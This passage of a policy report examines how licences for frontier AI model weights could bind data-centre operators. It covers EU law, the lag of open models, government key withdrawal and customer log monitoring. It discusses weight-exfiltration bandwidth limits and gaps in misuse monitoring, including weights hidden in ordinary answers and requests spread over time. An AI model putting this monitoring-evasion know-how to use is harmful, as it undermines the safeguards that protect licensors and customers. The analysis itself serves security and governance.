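In the European Union, the AI Act already requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a class that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. When that infrastructure is in an operator's building, the provider has to pass the duty on through the licence. An operator that modifies the model can become a provider itself, but the European Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the original training compute.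 If the example model took 10²⁶ operations to train, the whole site would need more than two and a half years to reach that threshold. Removing the model's refusals would take only a few chip-hours, so it would not change the operator's legal status.

The NIS2 directive, a more general EU law on cybersecurity, covers many cloud and data-centre companies, whatever software they run. They must manage security risks and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. NIS2 has no special rules for model weights, but it applies to the company that controls the data centre.

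| Rule | Status | Does it reach an operator that is not the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls of June 2026 | Withdrawn | The letter bound Anthropic; a general rule on weights could bind an operator |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | No |
| Illinois duties on weight security and audits | State law | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Through emergency orders, and perhaps if it fine-tunes the model |
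| EU AI Act, security duties for large models | In force | Only through the licence, unless it retrains the model on a huge scale |
| EU NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | Yes, if it is a covered company |

For now, then, most of the duties in a licence bind the operator only because it signed them.

### If open models are four months behind

Critics of strict protection point out that, by recent estimates, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Once a developer publishes a comparable model, anyone can download it, so a thief gains very little by stealing the licensed one.

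A four-month lag can still be valuable. The government's second June letter let organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 while the public could not, which gave them time to find and repair weaknesses. The average lag on general tests may also understate the lag in a particular dangerous skill. If open developers are catching up by distilling closed models, as American companies allege, the lag also depends partly on how well those models are protected.

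Stealing the model is pointless if it takes more than four months, because open models would have caught up by then. The licensor can therefore aim to limit hidden traffic so that a theft would take at least that long. If the thief compresses the example model sixteenfold, the limit is about 0.5 GB a day. At 5 GB a day, the thief would get about three and a half months of use before open models catch up.

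The objection is strongest against expensive measures for a single model. SL3 alone takes six to 12 months to introduce, and by then an open model may have matched the one it was meant to protect. The investment makes sense only if the site will host a series of new models. A licence could also relax its terms for an older model once an open model performs as well on an agreed set of dangerous tasks.

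### When a government can switch off the model

If a licensor can withdraw its keys, a government can order it to do so. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration has gained this kind of power over new models without authority from Congress. After the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The think tank describes a hypothetical administration that, before an election, secretly grants one political party trusted-partner status and denies it to the other.

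The same article accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but calls for public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of these safeguards. An initial order lapses after at most 45 days, the developer can demand a hearing at which the government must justify the order, and Congress receives a copy within three days. A final order needs written reasons and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

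These limits have gaps. Until a final order replaced the first one, courts could review the first only on constitutional grounds, and 45 days is long enough to affect an election. The bill's procedure would also be the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter was based on the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future administration might therefore argue that the bill didn't cover a similar letter.

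Foreign operators have reason to worry about losing access, because the June directive cut off customers worldwide. A bank in Turkey or Brazil might ask for 30 days' notice before its keys are withdrawn, but that would also give a dishonest operator a month to extract the weights. A compromise would require two of three parties, such as the licensor, the verifier and a neutral body abroad, to agree before a site loses its keys for more than a few days. The licensor could still withdraw the keys alone for a few days in an emergency, and no single government could keep a bank's service off indefinitely unless it controlled two of the three parties.

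### Customers' secrets

Monitoring requires someone to keep and examine records that may contain medical files, legal advice or news of a merger. Banks and other regulated firms used to avoid this by asking Anthropic to analyse their text and discard it at once. Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5, and kept the text for 30 days. It argued that serious misuse is often spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking one exchange at a time would miss it. Some customers accepted the argument but still could not use the models, because their own rules did not let them store such data with another company.

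Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps a customer's Claude logs in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the logs for signs of attacks, weapons work or stolen passwords. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. It charges nothing for the service, though customers pay for the storage. Anthropic has not said how long a period the automated review covers, so it is hard to judge whether an attacker could escape notice by spreading requests over time.

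The arrangement suits an honest bank, whose staff are already allowed to see the data and want to catch a thief using a colleague's password. It gives a licensor much less protection from a dishonest operator, because the alerts would go to the people breaking the terms. The system is also designed to detect misuse of the model, so it might not detect weights hidden in ordinary answers.

A licence could preserve this design's privacy and close part of that gap. The records would stay with the bank, and the verifier would receive only hashes of them, as it does from network taps. The automated review would send the verifier a count of its alerts but none of the text. If the count rose and the bank offered no explanation, the verifier could ask for recomputation on a sealed server in the building. The licence would have to specify in advance when a person may read the underlying text, and whether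 that person works for the bank, the verifier or a court.
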